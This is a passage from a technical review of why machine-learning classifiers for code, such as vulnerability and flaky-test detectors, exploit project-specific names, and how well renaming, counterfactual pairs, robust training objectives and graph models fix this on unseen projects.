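| Recognise the type of malware | 0.448 | 0.424 | 0.449 |
| Recognise the author | 0.261 | 0.223 | 0.200 |

Replacing names with random strings helped most in recognising algorithms, where the structure of the code matters more than its names. It hurt most in recognising authors, because programmers differ in how they choose names. It also lowered the F1 for predicting method names, the task Code2Vec was designed for, from 0.43 to 0.39. If a method only returns a variable called `name`, that variable's name is the only clue that the method is probably called `getName`.

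The network trained on random strings was also robust to renaming. Its F1 for predicting method names was 0.38 on ordinary test code and 0.39 on renamed code, while the F1 of the network trained on the full data with original names fell from 0.43 to 0.34. These results don't show that it would work better on a new codebase. For the seven tasks, Compton and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation without separating projects, so a project's other names could still have helped the classifier.

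Those other names are a serious gap for anyone trying to remove project shortcuts. Compton and colleagues replaced only variable names, so a line from the Orion test would still contain the product's name twice:

```java
OrionClient client = new OrionClient(port);     // original
OrionClient QKZMWRTB = new OrionClient(HVYPLDCE);   // random strings
```

Type placeholders could even add a third copy, because the variable's type is `OrionClient`. A better rule for a classifier meant for many codebases is to replace names of every kind that occur in only a few training projects, and to leave names like `sleep` and `malloc` alone. The program that prepares new code for the classifier then has to make the same replacements.

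### Renaming at random during training

A program can choose new names each time a training example is used, instead of removing names permanently. The classifier then trains on the same code under several sets of names, always with the same label. Compton and colleagues suggest a similar compromise for future work, in which the training data contain both original and renamed copies. The hope is that the classifier will use names when they help without depending on them.

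How often to rename is a matter of judgment. *VulnScout-C* (2026) describes a detector for C code whose training program applies its changes, including renaming, with a probability of 0.2. *Advising OpenMP Parallelization via a Graph-Based Approach with Transformers* (2023) describes a model that advises on running code in parallel. Its training program renames no variables in the first pass through the data, 10% in the second, and so on up to 40% from the fifth pass onwards.

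Renaming identifiers in only a few training passes leaves a project shortcut mostly intact. If the program renames an Orion test in one pass out of five, "orion" still appears in the other four and predicts the label as well as before. Renaming project-specific names in every pass removes the shortcut. Alternatively, the program can take the new names from other projects regardless of label, so that "orion" also appears in other projects' stable tests.

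Renaming identifiers in the training data may help little if the classifier didn't depend on the original names. In *Semantic Code Classification for Automated Machine Learning* (2022), hiding some of the variable names during training changed the scores of two classifiers by no more than the margin of error.

Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, tested whether such training helps with anything besides renaming. They trained six code models and tried eleven changes that leave the vulnerability label the same, such as renaming a function's parameters, changing their order or inserting code that never runs. These are the average changes in accuracy on Devign, compared with unchanged training and test data:

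| Training functions | Test functions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Changed | −0.025 |
| Changed in the same way | Changed | −0.007 |
| Changed in a different way | Changed | −0.032 |

Training on one kind of change made the models more robust to that kind but slightly less robust to the others. Training on a random mixture of changes helped somewhat with a change that wasn't in the mixture. A new codebase differs from the training data in many ways at once, so robustness to renaming is weak evidence that a classifier will work on one. The experiment didn't include a new codebase, since Devign's two projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, were in both the training and test data.

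Renaming parameters or functions lowered these models' performance by about one percentage point or less, while reordering parameters lowered it by 2 to 11 points. Parameter and function names therefore weren't the main weakness, at least for Devign. The experiment didn't cover the names of local variables or called functions.

Added code can also become a new shortcut. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) describes an attempt to make LineVul rely less on particular tokens by inserting dead code, which has no effect on a program's output. LineVul's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.46, but its recall fell from 0.99 to 0.65. The researchers had added the dead code mainly to vulnerable functions, to balance the two labels. A detector could therefore have learned that dead code signals a vulnerability, and then missed vulnerable test functions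 that had none. Inserting dead code equally often under both labels would prevent this. The study's training and test data also came from the same ten projects.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two versions of an example that differ only in what changes the label. Everything else, including the project's names, occurs once with each label, so it can't help a classifier predict the label. The pairs therefore balance the labels within every project, component and file.

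*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2020) developed the idea for ordinary text. One of its tasks is to decide how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise. A classifier that read only the hypothesis got 69% right on the usual test set, although the answer is supposed to depend on both sentences. The revised data pair the same hypothesis with different premises, which change the correct answer. After training on a mix of original and revised examples, the hypothesis-only classifier got 44% right.

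For a model that read both sentences, the accuracies were:

| Training examples | Original test data | Revised test data |
|---|---|---|
| 8,300 original | 77.8% | 55.4% |
| 8,300 original and revised | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| 500,000 original | 90.4% | 64.3% |

Classifiers trained on 8,300 mixed examples scored higher on the revised test data than those trained on 500,000 original examples. On the original test data, they scored about four points lower than classifiers trained on 8,300 original examples. But the revised test data came from the same revision process as the revised training data, so they don't test performance on text from a new source.

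For code, a function and its repaired version form a natural pair, though a classifier may learn to recognise the repair, as happened with the repaired tests in IDoFT. Risse and Böhme collected 13,100 function pairs from FFmpeg and QEMU and trained their six models on most of them. The models averaged 60% accuracy on the held-out pairs, where guessing gives 50%. On Devign's usual test data they averaged 56%, compared with 66% for models trained on the usual data and 54% for calling every function harmless. Training on the pairs evidently didn't produce a better general detector.

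#### VISION

Pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions exist only where someone has repaired the code, so Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025), in *VISION*, used the language model GPT-4o-mini to write the missing half of each pair. They took functions from PrimeVul related to one kind of flaw, a failure to check input properly. The model added such a flaw to each harmless function and removed it from each vulnerable one, changing as little as possible. They discarded failed attempts and kept 13,778 pairs.

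Their detector is a neural network that reads a graph of the code's structure. They trained it on different mixtures of original and rewritten functions and tested every version on the same held-out pairs. Trained only on original functions, it was 51.8% accurate and judged both halves correctly in only 4.5% of pairs. With the best mixtures, it was 97.8% accurate and judged both halves correctly in 95.8% of pairs.

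Egea and colleagues kept both versions of each function on the same side of the train-test split, but they don't report separating projects. The test pairs therefore probably came from projects that also appear in the training data, so the results don't show how the detector would perform on a new codebase.

The pairs also contain a new giveaway, because most of the original functions were harmless:

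| | Written by people | Rewritten by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 13,349 | 429 |
| Vulnerable | 429 | 13,349 |

A rule that calls every rewritten function vulnerable would be right 96.9% of the time. The rule would also get both halves of a pair right 96.9% of the time and both wrong in the remaining 3.1%. The published results for pairs can be compared with it:

| | Both right | Both wrong | Same verdict for both |
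|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship rule | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Trained on 50% original functions | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Trained on 70% original functions | 94.6% | 0.2% | 5.2% |

The results with 50% original functions nearly match what the authorship rule would produce. When 70% were original, the detector got very few pairs completely wrong, so it must have used something besides authorship.

Egea and colleagues repeated the rarer kinds of example during training, which makes authorship a less reliable clue there. But the training data had only about 340 different functions of each rare kind, so a network could memorise those and judge the rest by authorship. The clearest check would be a separate score for the roughly 43 test pairs in which a person wrote the vulnerable version.

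In one printed example, GPT-4o-mini left obvious signs that it had written the code by adding a parameter called `user_input` and a comment pointing out the vulnerability. A network that reads a graph of the code may not receive the comment, but it can receive the parameter's name. The "vulnerable" label is also uncertain, because the new input goes straight to another function that might check it.

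#### Writing pairs without a giveaway

A classifier can also use signs of a repair as a shortcut for labeling a test stable, so pairs of flaky and stable tests should include several kinds of repair. The training data should also contain stable tests that never needed repair.

Larger edits may help too. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) write in *NeuroCounterfactuals* that most methods for generating counterfactual text make minimal edits, which tend to be simplistic. Allowing larger edits improved sentiment classification, including on text from other domains. However, larger edits also leave more room for accidental differences between the original and the counterfactual.

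If a language model writes the pairs, it should also rewrite some functions without changing their labels, so that original and rewritten code each occur equally often under both labels. The experimenter can delete comments, run the single-token rules on the pairs, and train a second classifier to tell original functions from rewritten ones, as Kaushik and colleagues did for their text. If that classifier succeeds, the rewriting leaves detectable traces, and both labels need the same mix of original and rewritten code. The final test should use only code written by people, from projects not used in the pairs.

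## Changing the training objective

An experimenter can also change the objective, the quantity that training minimises, without changing the training examples. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a classifier will use the token "orion" if that lowers the average. The methods below change the objective to make such a token less useful, and differ mainly in what the experimenter has to supply.

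| Method | What the experimenter must supply |
|---|---|
| Reweighting, product of experts | A classifier that uses only the suspected shortcut |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | The group of every training example, such as its project and label |
| Invariant risk minimisation | The project of every training example |
| Gradient reversal | The project, or whatever else the classifier should ignore |
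| Just Train Twice | Groups for the validation examples only |
| Last-layer retraining | Groups for a small, balanced set of examples |

The imaginary projects Orion and Vega can illustrate most of them. Orion has 100 flaky and 20 stable tests, and Vega has 20 flaky and 400 stable ones. Suppose a fixed wait occurs in 80% of the flaky tests and 20% of the stable tests in both projects. The wait is then a real sign of flakiness, while the project's name is a shortcut.

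### Methods that need a model of the shortcut

Reweighting begins with a classifier that uses only the suspected shortcut. The experimenter then trains the main classifier, giving less weight to examples that the shortcut alone predicts well. A simple weight is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the shortcut-only classifier gives to the correct label. If it uses only the project's name, it gives every Orion test an 83% chance of being flaky and every Vega test a 5% chance:

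| Group | Tests | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion, flaky | 100 | 0.17 | 16.7 |
| Orion, stable | 20 | 0.83 | 16.7 |
| Vega, flaky | 20 | 0.95 | 19.0 |
| Vega, stable | 400 | 0.05 | 19.0 |

Reweighting gives flaky and stable tests the same total weight within each project. For a shortcut as simple as the project's name, this has the same effect as balancing the labels within each project, so the extra classifier is unnecessary. The classifier could be more useful for a shortcut made up of many tokens, which would be hard to balance by hand.

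A product of experts multiplies the probabilities from the main classifier and the shortcut-only classifier, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the loss from the result. If the main classifier gives a flaky Orion test a 50% chance of being flaky, the rescaled product is 83%, so the loss is 0.18 instead of the 0.69 it would be with the main classifier alone. The shortcut-only classifier already supplies all the information in the project's name, so the main classifier can't lower the average loss by using the name as well. After training, the experimenter uses only the main classifier.

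Both methods can also remove useful information. If the shortcut-only classifier reads all the identifiers, it will learn that `sleep` is associated with flakiness, and the training objective will reward the main classifier less for learning this association.

The training loss can also penalise the classifier for relying on particular parts of the input. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a method called Right for the Right Reasons, which raises the loss when irrelevant parts of an example receive high attribution scores. For code, the experimenter could mark names that occur in only a few projects as irrelevant.

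### Methods that need group labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of (1 / n_g) × Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, g for a group and n_g for the number of examples in that group, which the sum covers. Training gives more weight to groups with higher losses.

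Two projects and two labels form four groups. The table compares two classifiers. One uses the project's name and whether the test has a wait, and predicts the actual share of flaky tests for each combination. The other ignores the name and predicts an 80% chance of flakiness if the test has a wait and 20% if it doesn't.

| | Name and wait | Wait only |
|---|---|---|
| Orion, flaky | 0.16 | 0.50 |
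| Orion, stable | 1.26 | 0.50 |
| Vega, flaky | 2.31 | 0.50 |
| Vega, stable | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average over all 540 tests | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Worst group | 2.31 | 0.50 |

Ordinary training produces the first classifier because its average loss is lower. Group DRO produces the second because no classifier limited to these two features has a lower loss in its worst group. However, the second classifier has a higher average loss than the first on Orion and Vega, where the project's name predicts the label. Its predicted probabilities are also wrong for these projects. For example, it gives a Vega test with a wait an 80% chance of being flaky, but only 17% of those tests are.

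Group DRO would keep the shortcut if the experimenter grouped the tests by project alone, because the first classifier has a lower loss than the second in both projects (0.34 in Orion and 0.15 in Vega, compared with 0.50 in each). Groups therefore have to combine the project with the label, which can make them very small. PrimeVul has only about nine vulnerable functions per project, so a few wrong labels could give a group the highest loss.

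Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, tried Group DRO on PrimeVul against a different shortcut, the length of a function. Longer functions are more often vulnerable, and ranking functions by length alone gives an AUC of 0.813. The researchers divided the functions into five groups by length and trained CodeBERT with and without Group DRO:

| | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
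|---|---|---|
| Correlation of predictions with length, harmless functions | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| AUC | 0.836 | 0.797 |
| AUC between functions of similar length | 0.670 | 0.623 |

Group DRO reduced the classifier's dependence on length. But the last row shows that the classifier also became worse at telling apart functions of similar length, so it didn't learn to use better evidence in place of length.

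Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for features from which the same final classifier is the best one in every project. The usual version adds a penalty to each project's loss:

Σ over projects e of [ L_e + λ × (dL_e / dw)² ]

L_e is the average loss in project e, w is a number that multiplies all the classifier's scores, and the derivative is taken at w = 1. The derivative is zero if scaling the scores up or down slightly wouldn't improve the predictions for that project. λ controls the strength of the penalty.

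A difference in base rates can cause IRM to penalise a useful feature. A test with a wait is flaky 95% of the time in Orion but 17% of the time in Vega, so no single prediction for tests with a wait is best in both projects. Yet the wait multiplies the odds of flakiness by 16 in both. Bian and colleagues avoid this problem in one part of their IRM-based method by using the same feature weights for every length group but giving each group its own starting score.

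Gradient reversal adds an output to the network that tries to predict the project from the network's internal representation of the code. Training improves this output but changes the rest of the network to make the project harder to predict, so the representation contains less information about the project. This can conflict with the main task. In Orion and Vega, someone who knew only whether each test was flaky could guess its project correctly 93% of the time, compared with 78% for always guessing Vega. Removing all information about the project would therefore also remove information about flakiness. Applying gradient reversal separately to flaky and stable tests avoids this conflict.

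### Methods that need few group labels

Just Train Twice trains an ordinary classifier, then trains again with more weight on the examples the first classifier got wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) explains that these examples stand in for the small groups, because the experimenter doesn't have group labels.

In the example, the classifier that uses the name and the wait flags every Orion test and no Vega test, so it misclassifies the 20 stable Orion tests and the 20 flaky Vega tests. If each of these mistakes counts ten times, flaky tests make up a third of the total weight in both projects, and the project's name no longer predicts the label. If each counts 50 times, the flaky share becomes 9% in Orion and 71% in Vega, so the name now predicts that Orion tests are stable and Vega tests are flaky.

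The experimenter must therefore choose the factor carefully. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that this method still needs group labels for a small validation set. Wrong labels are another danger, because a good classifier's predictions will often differ from them. Risse and colleagues judged most of the "vulnerable" labels they checked in BigVul to be wrong, and the second round of training could give extra weight to many of these errors.

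Last-layer retraining, also known as deep feature reweighting (DFR), takes an ordinary trained classifier and retrains only its final layer, using a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. For Orion and Vega, this set could contain 20 tests from each of the four groups. Retraining is quick, but CodeBERT represents each piece of code with 768 numbers, so a final layer with 768 weights could easily overfit 80 tests. The method also relies on ordinary training having already produced useful features.

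The groups become smaller still when there are several shortcuts, according to the same 2025 paper on image classifiers. For instance, if the age of the code also predicts the label, Orion and Vega need eight groups instead of four.

### A comparison on unseen projects

Li and colleagues tested several of these methods on CodeBERT. For vulnerability detection, they used the same 700 known and 200 new projects as in their attribution experiment. For type inference, which means predicting the type of a variable or function in TypeScript, they trained on 162 projects and tested on 44 new ones.

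Their comparison includes adversarial training, which adds a second copy of each training example that a program has altered to mislead the classifier, for instance by renaming variables. They also propose their own method, batch partition regularisation (BPR), for use with adversarial training or gradient reversal. BPR sorts the training examples so that each batch contains similar code, then adds this penalty:

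average over same-label pairs in a batch of [ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) × (1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ)) ]

Here κ measures how similar two pieces of code are, r is the network's representation of each piece, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two representations. The penalty is high when similar code with the same label has different representations. For vulnerabilities, the similarity depends on the possible paths through the code. For types, it depends on the words close to the variable in the code's syntax tree. The penalty's strength starts at zero, because a strong penalty early in training can stop the representations from improving. It reaches 46% of its full value a tenth of the way through training and 99% by the halfway point.

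The table gives accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Altered" means code from the new projects that a program had changed to mislead the classifier.

| Training method | Vulnerabilities, known projects | New projects | New, altered | Types, known projects | New projects | New, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.66 | 64.01 | 61.50 | 62.88 | 51.20 | 39.78 |
| Reweighting | 80.34 | 61.99 | 58.64 | 63.17 | 53.10 | 41.47 |
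| Product of experts | 81.24 | 63.09 | 58.12 | 60.11 | 25.30 | 17.46 |
| Gradient reversal | 81.84 | 64.52 | 63.21 | 61.11 | 51.33 | 39.93 |
| Gradient reversal with BPR | 82.28 | 64.57 | 64.56 | 62.97 | 51.35 | 41.89 |
| Adversarial training | 82.12 | 64.53 | 63.31 | 63.10 | 54.00 | 54.56 |
| Adversarial training with BPR | 82.76 | 64.72 | 64.83 | 63.36 | 53.48 | 55.74 |

On the vulnerability task, the best method raised accuracy on new projects from 64.01% to 64.72%. This gain of 0.7 points is 4% of the 17.7-point gap between known and new projects under ordinary training. Accuracy on known projects rose more, so the gap widened slightly to 18.0 points.

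Type inference improved more. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on new projects from 51.20% to 54.00%, which recovers about a quarter of an 11.7-point gap. BPR contributed little on new projects in either task, changing accuracy by between −0.5 and +0.2 points, and the results table doesn't show how much the five runs varied. BPR also doesn't account for which project each example came from. The most similar functions in a batch may often come from the same project, and then the penalty doesn't discourage project-specific features. Restricting it to pairs from different projects might work better.

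The gains on altered code were much larger, at 3.3 points for vulnerabilities and 16.0 for types. These gains partly reflect the training itself, because adversarial training uses examples altered by the same procedure as the test code. When BPR was added, the classifier did no worse on altered code than on unaltered code from the new projects. But it was still about 18 points less accurate on new projects than on known ones, so resistance to these alterations did almost nothing to close that gap for vulnerabilities.

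Reweighting and the product of experts both lowered accuracy in detecting vulnerabilities in new projects. Li and colleagues suggest that these methods need a clear division between biased and unbiased examples, which code lacks because every example contains names. The product of experts did especially badly in type inference, where accuracy fell to 25.30% on new projects but stayed at 60.11% on known ones. A successful remedy should have narrowed this gap, so the classifier evidently still depended on something specific to the known projects.

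### Subtracting the effect of names

A method designed for code tries to separate the useful and misleading effects of names. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, call it CREAM. The same network scores three versions of each example: the names alone, the code without the names, and the complete code. Training improves the predictions from the names, from the code without them, and from the average of all three scores. When the classifier is in use, the final score is

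score = S_code + S_all + (1 − α) × S_names

The parameter α determines how much of the names' direct effect to subtract. Suppose a stable Orion test gets a score of +2.0 from its names, −1.5 from the rest of the code and +0.5 from the complete code, where a positive total means "flaky". With α at 0, the total is 1.0 and the classifier flags the test. Raising α to 0.6 subtracts 1.2, which brings the total to −0.2, so the classifier no longer flags the test.

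Even with α at 1, names still affect the score for the complete code. Gao and colleagues keep this effect deliberately, because names can help explain what the rest of the code does. But a network can also learn a product name from the complete code, and the formula doesn't remove that effect. For C code, they also don't count the name of a called function as an identifier, so a project's own function names can remain in the version that is supposed to contain no names.

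Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on Devign, where 54% of the test functions are harmless. These are the accuracies for CodeBERT:

| | Original test code | Randomly renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.47% | 57.24% |
| CREAM without the subtraction (α = 0) | 63.87% | 61.31% |
| CREAM | 64.05% | 62.01% |

CREAM made the classifier much more robust to renaming, but 4.1 of the 4.8 points came from training on the three versions and only 0.7 from the subtraction. On the original code, the gain of 0.58 points amounts to 16 of 2,732 functions. Each figure is the best of three runs, which makes such a small difference even less certain.

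This experiment provides no evidence about unseen projects, because both of Devign's projects were in the training and test data.

### CausalVul

Rahman and colleagues tested their method, CausalVul, across data sets. It is designed to put the effect of names into a separate input that the experimenter can later neutralise. An ordinary code model first produces a representation r of the function. A second representation, M, comes from a different function that has the same label and shares some of the suspicious names. Rahman and colleagues expect M to contain mostly superficial features because it is taken from an early layer of the network. A small network then learns to predict the label from r and M together.

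For a new function, CausalVul combines r with the M of 40 randomly chosen training functions and averages the predictions:

P(vulnerable) = (1 / 40) × Σ P(vulnerable | r, M_k)

The names in M are meant to cancel out because they come from random functions, not the one being examined. But r comes from a model whose input included the function's names, so r can still contain a shortcut. Rahman and colleagues say they are not sure whether r contains the real causes of vulnerabilities.

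They applied the method to CodeBERT and two related models, training on either Devign or BigVul and testing on the other. The table shows F1 scores, using the best of six CausalVul variants for each model. The last column is calculated from the share of vulnerable functions.

| Training and test data | Method | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign to BigVul | Ordinary | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
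| Devign to BigVul | CausalVul | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| BigVul to Devign | Ordinary | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| BigVul to Devign | CausalVul | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 |

In the first direction, the best variants scored at most 0.02 above a classifier that flags everything. Choosing the best of six variants by test score also slightly favours CausalVul.

UniXcoder's F1 tripled in the second direction, but F1 can rise simply because a classifier flags more functions. If 46% of the functions are vulnerable, flagging 4% of them at random gives an F1 of about 0.07, and flagging 14% at random gives 0.21. Models trained on BigVul, where about 6% of functions are vulnerable, probably flag too few functions on Devign. CausalVul may have improved their ability to find vulnerabilities, or it may only have made them flag more functions. MCC or PR-AUC would distinguish between these two explanations.

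The two data sets also share a project, FFmpeg. Rahman and colleagues mention excluding it when they tested on BigVul, but not when they tested on Devign.

### Ranking a function above its repair

Bian and colleagues propose an objective that uses pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. It adds the following loss for each pair:

log(1 + exp(−(S_vulnerable − S_repaired)))

The loss is low when the vulnerable version scores higher than the other version. In a classifier that adds up token weights, a project name that occurs in both versions contributes equally to both scores and cancels out. This part of the objective therefore neither rewards nor penalises using the name, but the ordinary loss on individual functions still rewards it.

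With ordinary training, CodeBERT assigned the vulnerable version a higher probability of being vulnerable in 41.9% of PrimeVul's test pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. Repairs usually make a function longer, and the classifier associated length with vulnerability. Adding the pair loss alone raised the figure to 48.8%. The full method, which also takes the whole function as input and reduces the effect of length, reached 59.4%.

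The improvement came with a drop in F1 on individual functions, from 0.225 to 0.193. Giving the pair loss more weight raised the share of correctly ordered pairs to 64.3% but lowered the F1 to 0.154. PrimeVul's official split is by date, so these results don't show how the method performs on unseen projects.

### Comparisons with ordinary training outside code

Researchers in general machine learning have compared many more methods, mostly on images. They call each source of data a domain, which for code could be a project. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven image data sets. It tried each method with 20 random combinations of settings for each test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

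The table shows average accuracy on unseen domains, with three ways of choosing the settings:

| Data for choosing settings | Ordinary | Group DRO | IRM | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 63.8% | 61.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9% | 68.4% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

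No specialised method beat ordinary training by as much as one point on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ordinary training also outperformed the best previously published results on four of the data sets. They attribute this to larger networks, varied copies of the training images, careful tuning and, in one case, more training data. Earlier papers may therefore have made their methods look better by comparing them with weak baselines.

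On the code completion task in *WILDS*, IRM did no better than ordinary training, and neither did CORAL, a method that makes the features of different domains statistically similar. On a task with molecules, IRM and CORAL fit even the training data poorly, with average precisions of 15.9% and 20.0%, compared with 36.1% for ordinary training. *WILDS* gives small groups as one reason these methods struggle, so they may also struggle on data sets with hundreds of small projects.

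Comparisons from 2026 mostly agree with the 2020 result. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested alternative training objectives on phone sensor data. In one of its two settings, none was significantly better than ordinary training and several were significantly worse. In the other, there were no significant differences on average. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still describes the 2020 result as pivotal for the field.

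Delzer and Bender found more encouraging results for images with very strong shortcuts and little training data. Methods based on explanations of the classifier's decisions generally did better than Group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistently effective. It adds altered examples to the training data, so it is more like counterfactual pairs than a new objective.

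These comparisons don't rule out a benefit for code. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz treated each domain as one group in Group DRO, and in the Orion example, grouping by project alone leaves the shortcut in place. None of the studies described here tested Group DRO on unseen projects with groups that combine project and label.

Ordinary training can still work poorly on new projects, despite its success in these comparisons. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, 2026) tested CodeBERT and a newer code model, Qwen2.5-Coder, on vulnerable and repaired functions. Accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points under the changes tested, and it fell more sharply on new projects than on newer code or unfamiliar kinds of flaw.

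### Choosing settings without undoing the remedy

Most of these methods have a setting for the strength of the remedy, such as λ in IRM, α in CREAM or the extra weight in Just Train Twice. Experimenters usually try several values and keep the one that scores best on validation data. If that data comes from the same projects as the training data, the shortcut also works on it, so this procedure tends to select a weak remedy or none.

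On a validation set with the same proportions as Orion and Vega, the classifier that uses both the name and the wait has an MCC of 0.79, and the one that uses only the wait has an MCC of 0.53. The experimenter would therefore keep the classifier that uses both. In a new project, no test contains "orion". If that classifier treats these tests like Vega's, it flags none of them and its MCC is 0. If waits are as informative in the new project and 20% of its tests are flaky, the wait-only classifier would have an MCC of 0.51.

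Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured images of handwritten digits in which the relation between colour and label changes from one domain to another. When they chose settings using the training domains, IRM had an accuracy of 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they chose settings using the test domain, IRM reached 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could reduce the model's reliance on colour, but not with the settings chosen on the usual validation data.

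If the codebase where the classifier will run has no labels yet, an experimenter can't use it to choose settings. The closest substitute is a third group of projects, as in grouped cross-validation. Rahman and colleagues instead selected each trained model by its F1 on validation data from the data set it was trained on. CausalVul might do better on other data sets if its models were selected differently. Li and colleagues set aside 100 projects for validation, so this problem is less likely to explain their small gains, although they fixed some settings in advance.

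In the comparison on images, choosing settings by holding out each training domain in turn gave worse results than using held-out examples from all of them, which seems to contradict this advice. For ordinary training, average accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.8%. But Colored MNIST accounts for 2.5 of those 3.2 points. The image data sets also have few domains, often only four, so holding one out removes much more of the variety in the training data than holding out 10 of 57 software projects does.

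A small set of validation projects can still give misleading results. Delzer and Bender found that tuning became unreliable when the validation data contained few examples from the small groups that reveal a shortcut. Trying many settings adds to the problem. If an experimenter tries 20 equally good settings and each measured MCC has a standard error of 0.03, the best score will typically be about 0.06 too high by luck. Ordinary training therefore needs the same number of attempts as the remedy, and the final comparison needs test projects that were not used to choose the settings.

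## Changing the model or what it is given to read

In the studies described so far, changing the training data or objective did little to improve accuracy on new projects. Another option is to use a model that depends less on names, or to give the model information that makes names less important.

### Graphs and data flow

A graph model represents code as nodes, such as statements, joined by edges. A control-flow edge joins two statements if one can run directly after the other. A data-dependence edge joins two statements if one sets a variable that the other uses. A graph neural network starts with a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates each list using those of neighbouring nodes. It then combines all the lists to predict the label.

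Data flow can expose a flaw without using the variable's name:

```c
char *str = NULL;              // definition 1
if (argc > 1)
    str = malloc(10 * argc);   // definition 2
str[0] = 'x';
```

Either definition of `str` can reach the last line. If the first one does, the program writes through a null pointer, whatever the variable is called.

*Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) introduced DeepDFA, a graph network that imitates dataflow analysis. It describes each definition by the function called, the data type, the constants and the operators. The second definition becomes `malloc`, `char*`, `10` and `*`. DeepDFA keeps only the 1,000 most frequent values of each property, which excludes most project-specific functions and types. A function specific to one large project could still be kept, because DeepDFA selects values by how often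 they occur, not by how many projects use them.

The researchers tested DeepDFA and two text models on BigVul, with and without the test projects in the training data. These are F1 scores:

| Model | Known projects | New projects | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA | 0.705 | 0.686 | 0.019 |
| LineVul | 0.840 | 0.714 | 0.127 |
| UniXcoder | 0.863 | 0.767 | 0.096 |
| UniXcoder with DeepDFA | 0.899 | 0.781 | 0.118 |

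DeepDFA's score fell least, but both text models still scored higher on new projects. Adding DeepDFA to UniXcoder gained another 0.014 there.

BigVul's labels make all these scores hard to interpret. A detector that flagged exactly the flawed functions would have an F1 of about 0.56, based on Risse and colleagues' estimate of the label errors. Every model in the table beat that on new projects, so they probably learned something about how the labels were made that holds across projects. The pattern DeepDFA learned may be simple. On the usual random split, its F1 was 0.68 whether it trained on 755 functions or 150,908, and a version that used only data types did equally well.

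DeepDFA's developers also tested it on 17 faulty and 5 repaired C programs from DbgBench, a collection that professional programmers had checked. DeepDFA flagged an average of 8.7 faulty programs (51%), while LineVul and UniXcoder flagged none. But it also flagged two of the repaired programs (40%). With so few programs, the difference between these rates is too small to show that DeepDFA can tell faulty code from repaired code.

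#### A graph network on 95 unseen projects

Farmer, Ufuktepe and colleagues tested VulGNN, a small graph network, on the 95 unseen projects from the DiverseVul study and compared its F1 with that study's published scores (*Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network*, 2026). "Tuned" means the earlier researchers had optimised the model's settings, and the last row is calculated from the share of vulnerable functions.

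| Model | Random split | New projects |
|---|---|---|
| VulGNN (graph) | 0.404 | 0.182 |
| ReVeal (graph) | 0.298 | 0.087 |
| CodeT5 Small, tuned | 0.483 | 0.172 |
| CodeBERT, tuned | 0.417 | 0.147 |
| CodeBERT | 0.379 | 0.119 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.368 | 0.093 |
| Flag everything | 0.15 | 0.07 |

Farmer and colleagues describe VulGNN as improving on the best earlier model by about 6% on new projects. The absolute gain is 0.01, and they ran no significance test. VulGNN also lost more than half its F1 on new projects, much as the text models did.

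One reason could be that VulGNN still reads names. By default, each node contains up to eight tokens of source text, so a word like "orion" can reach the network. The design also allows nodes that contain only their type, which is one of 44, such as a call or an assignment. Testing that version on new projects would show how much the structure contributes without the names.

GraphCodeBERT has the same number of parameters as CodeBERT but also learned from data flow during pre-training. It did slightly worse than CodeBERT on both splits.

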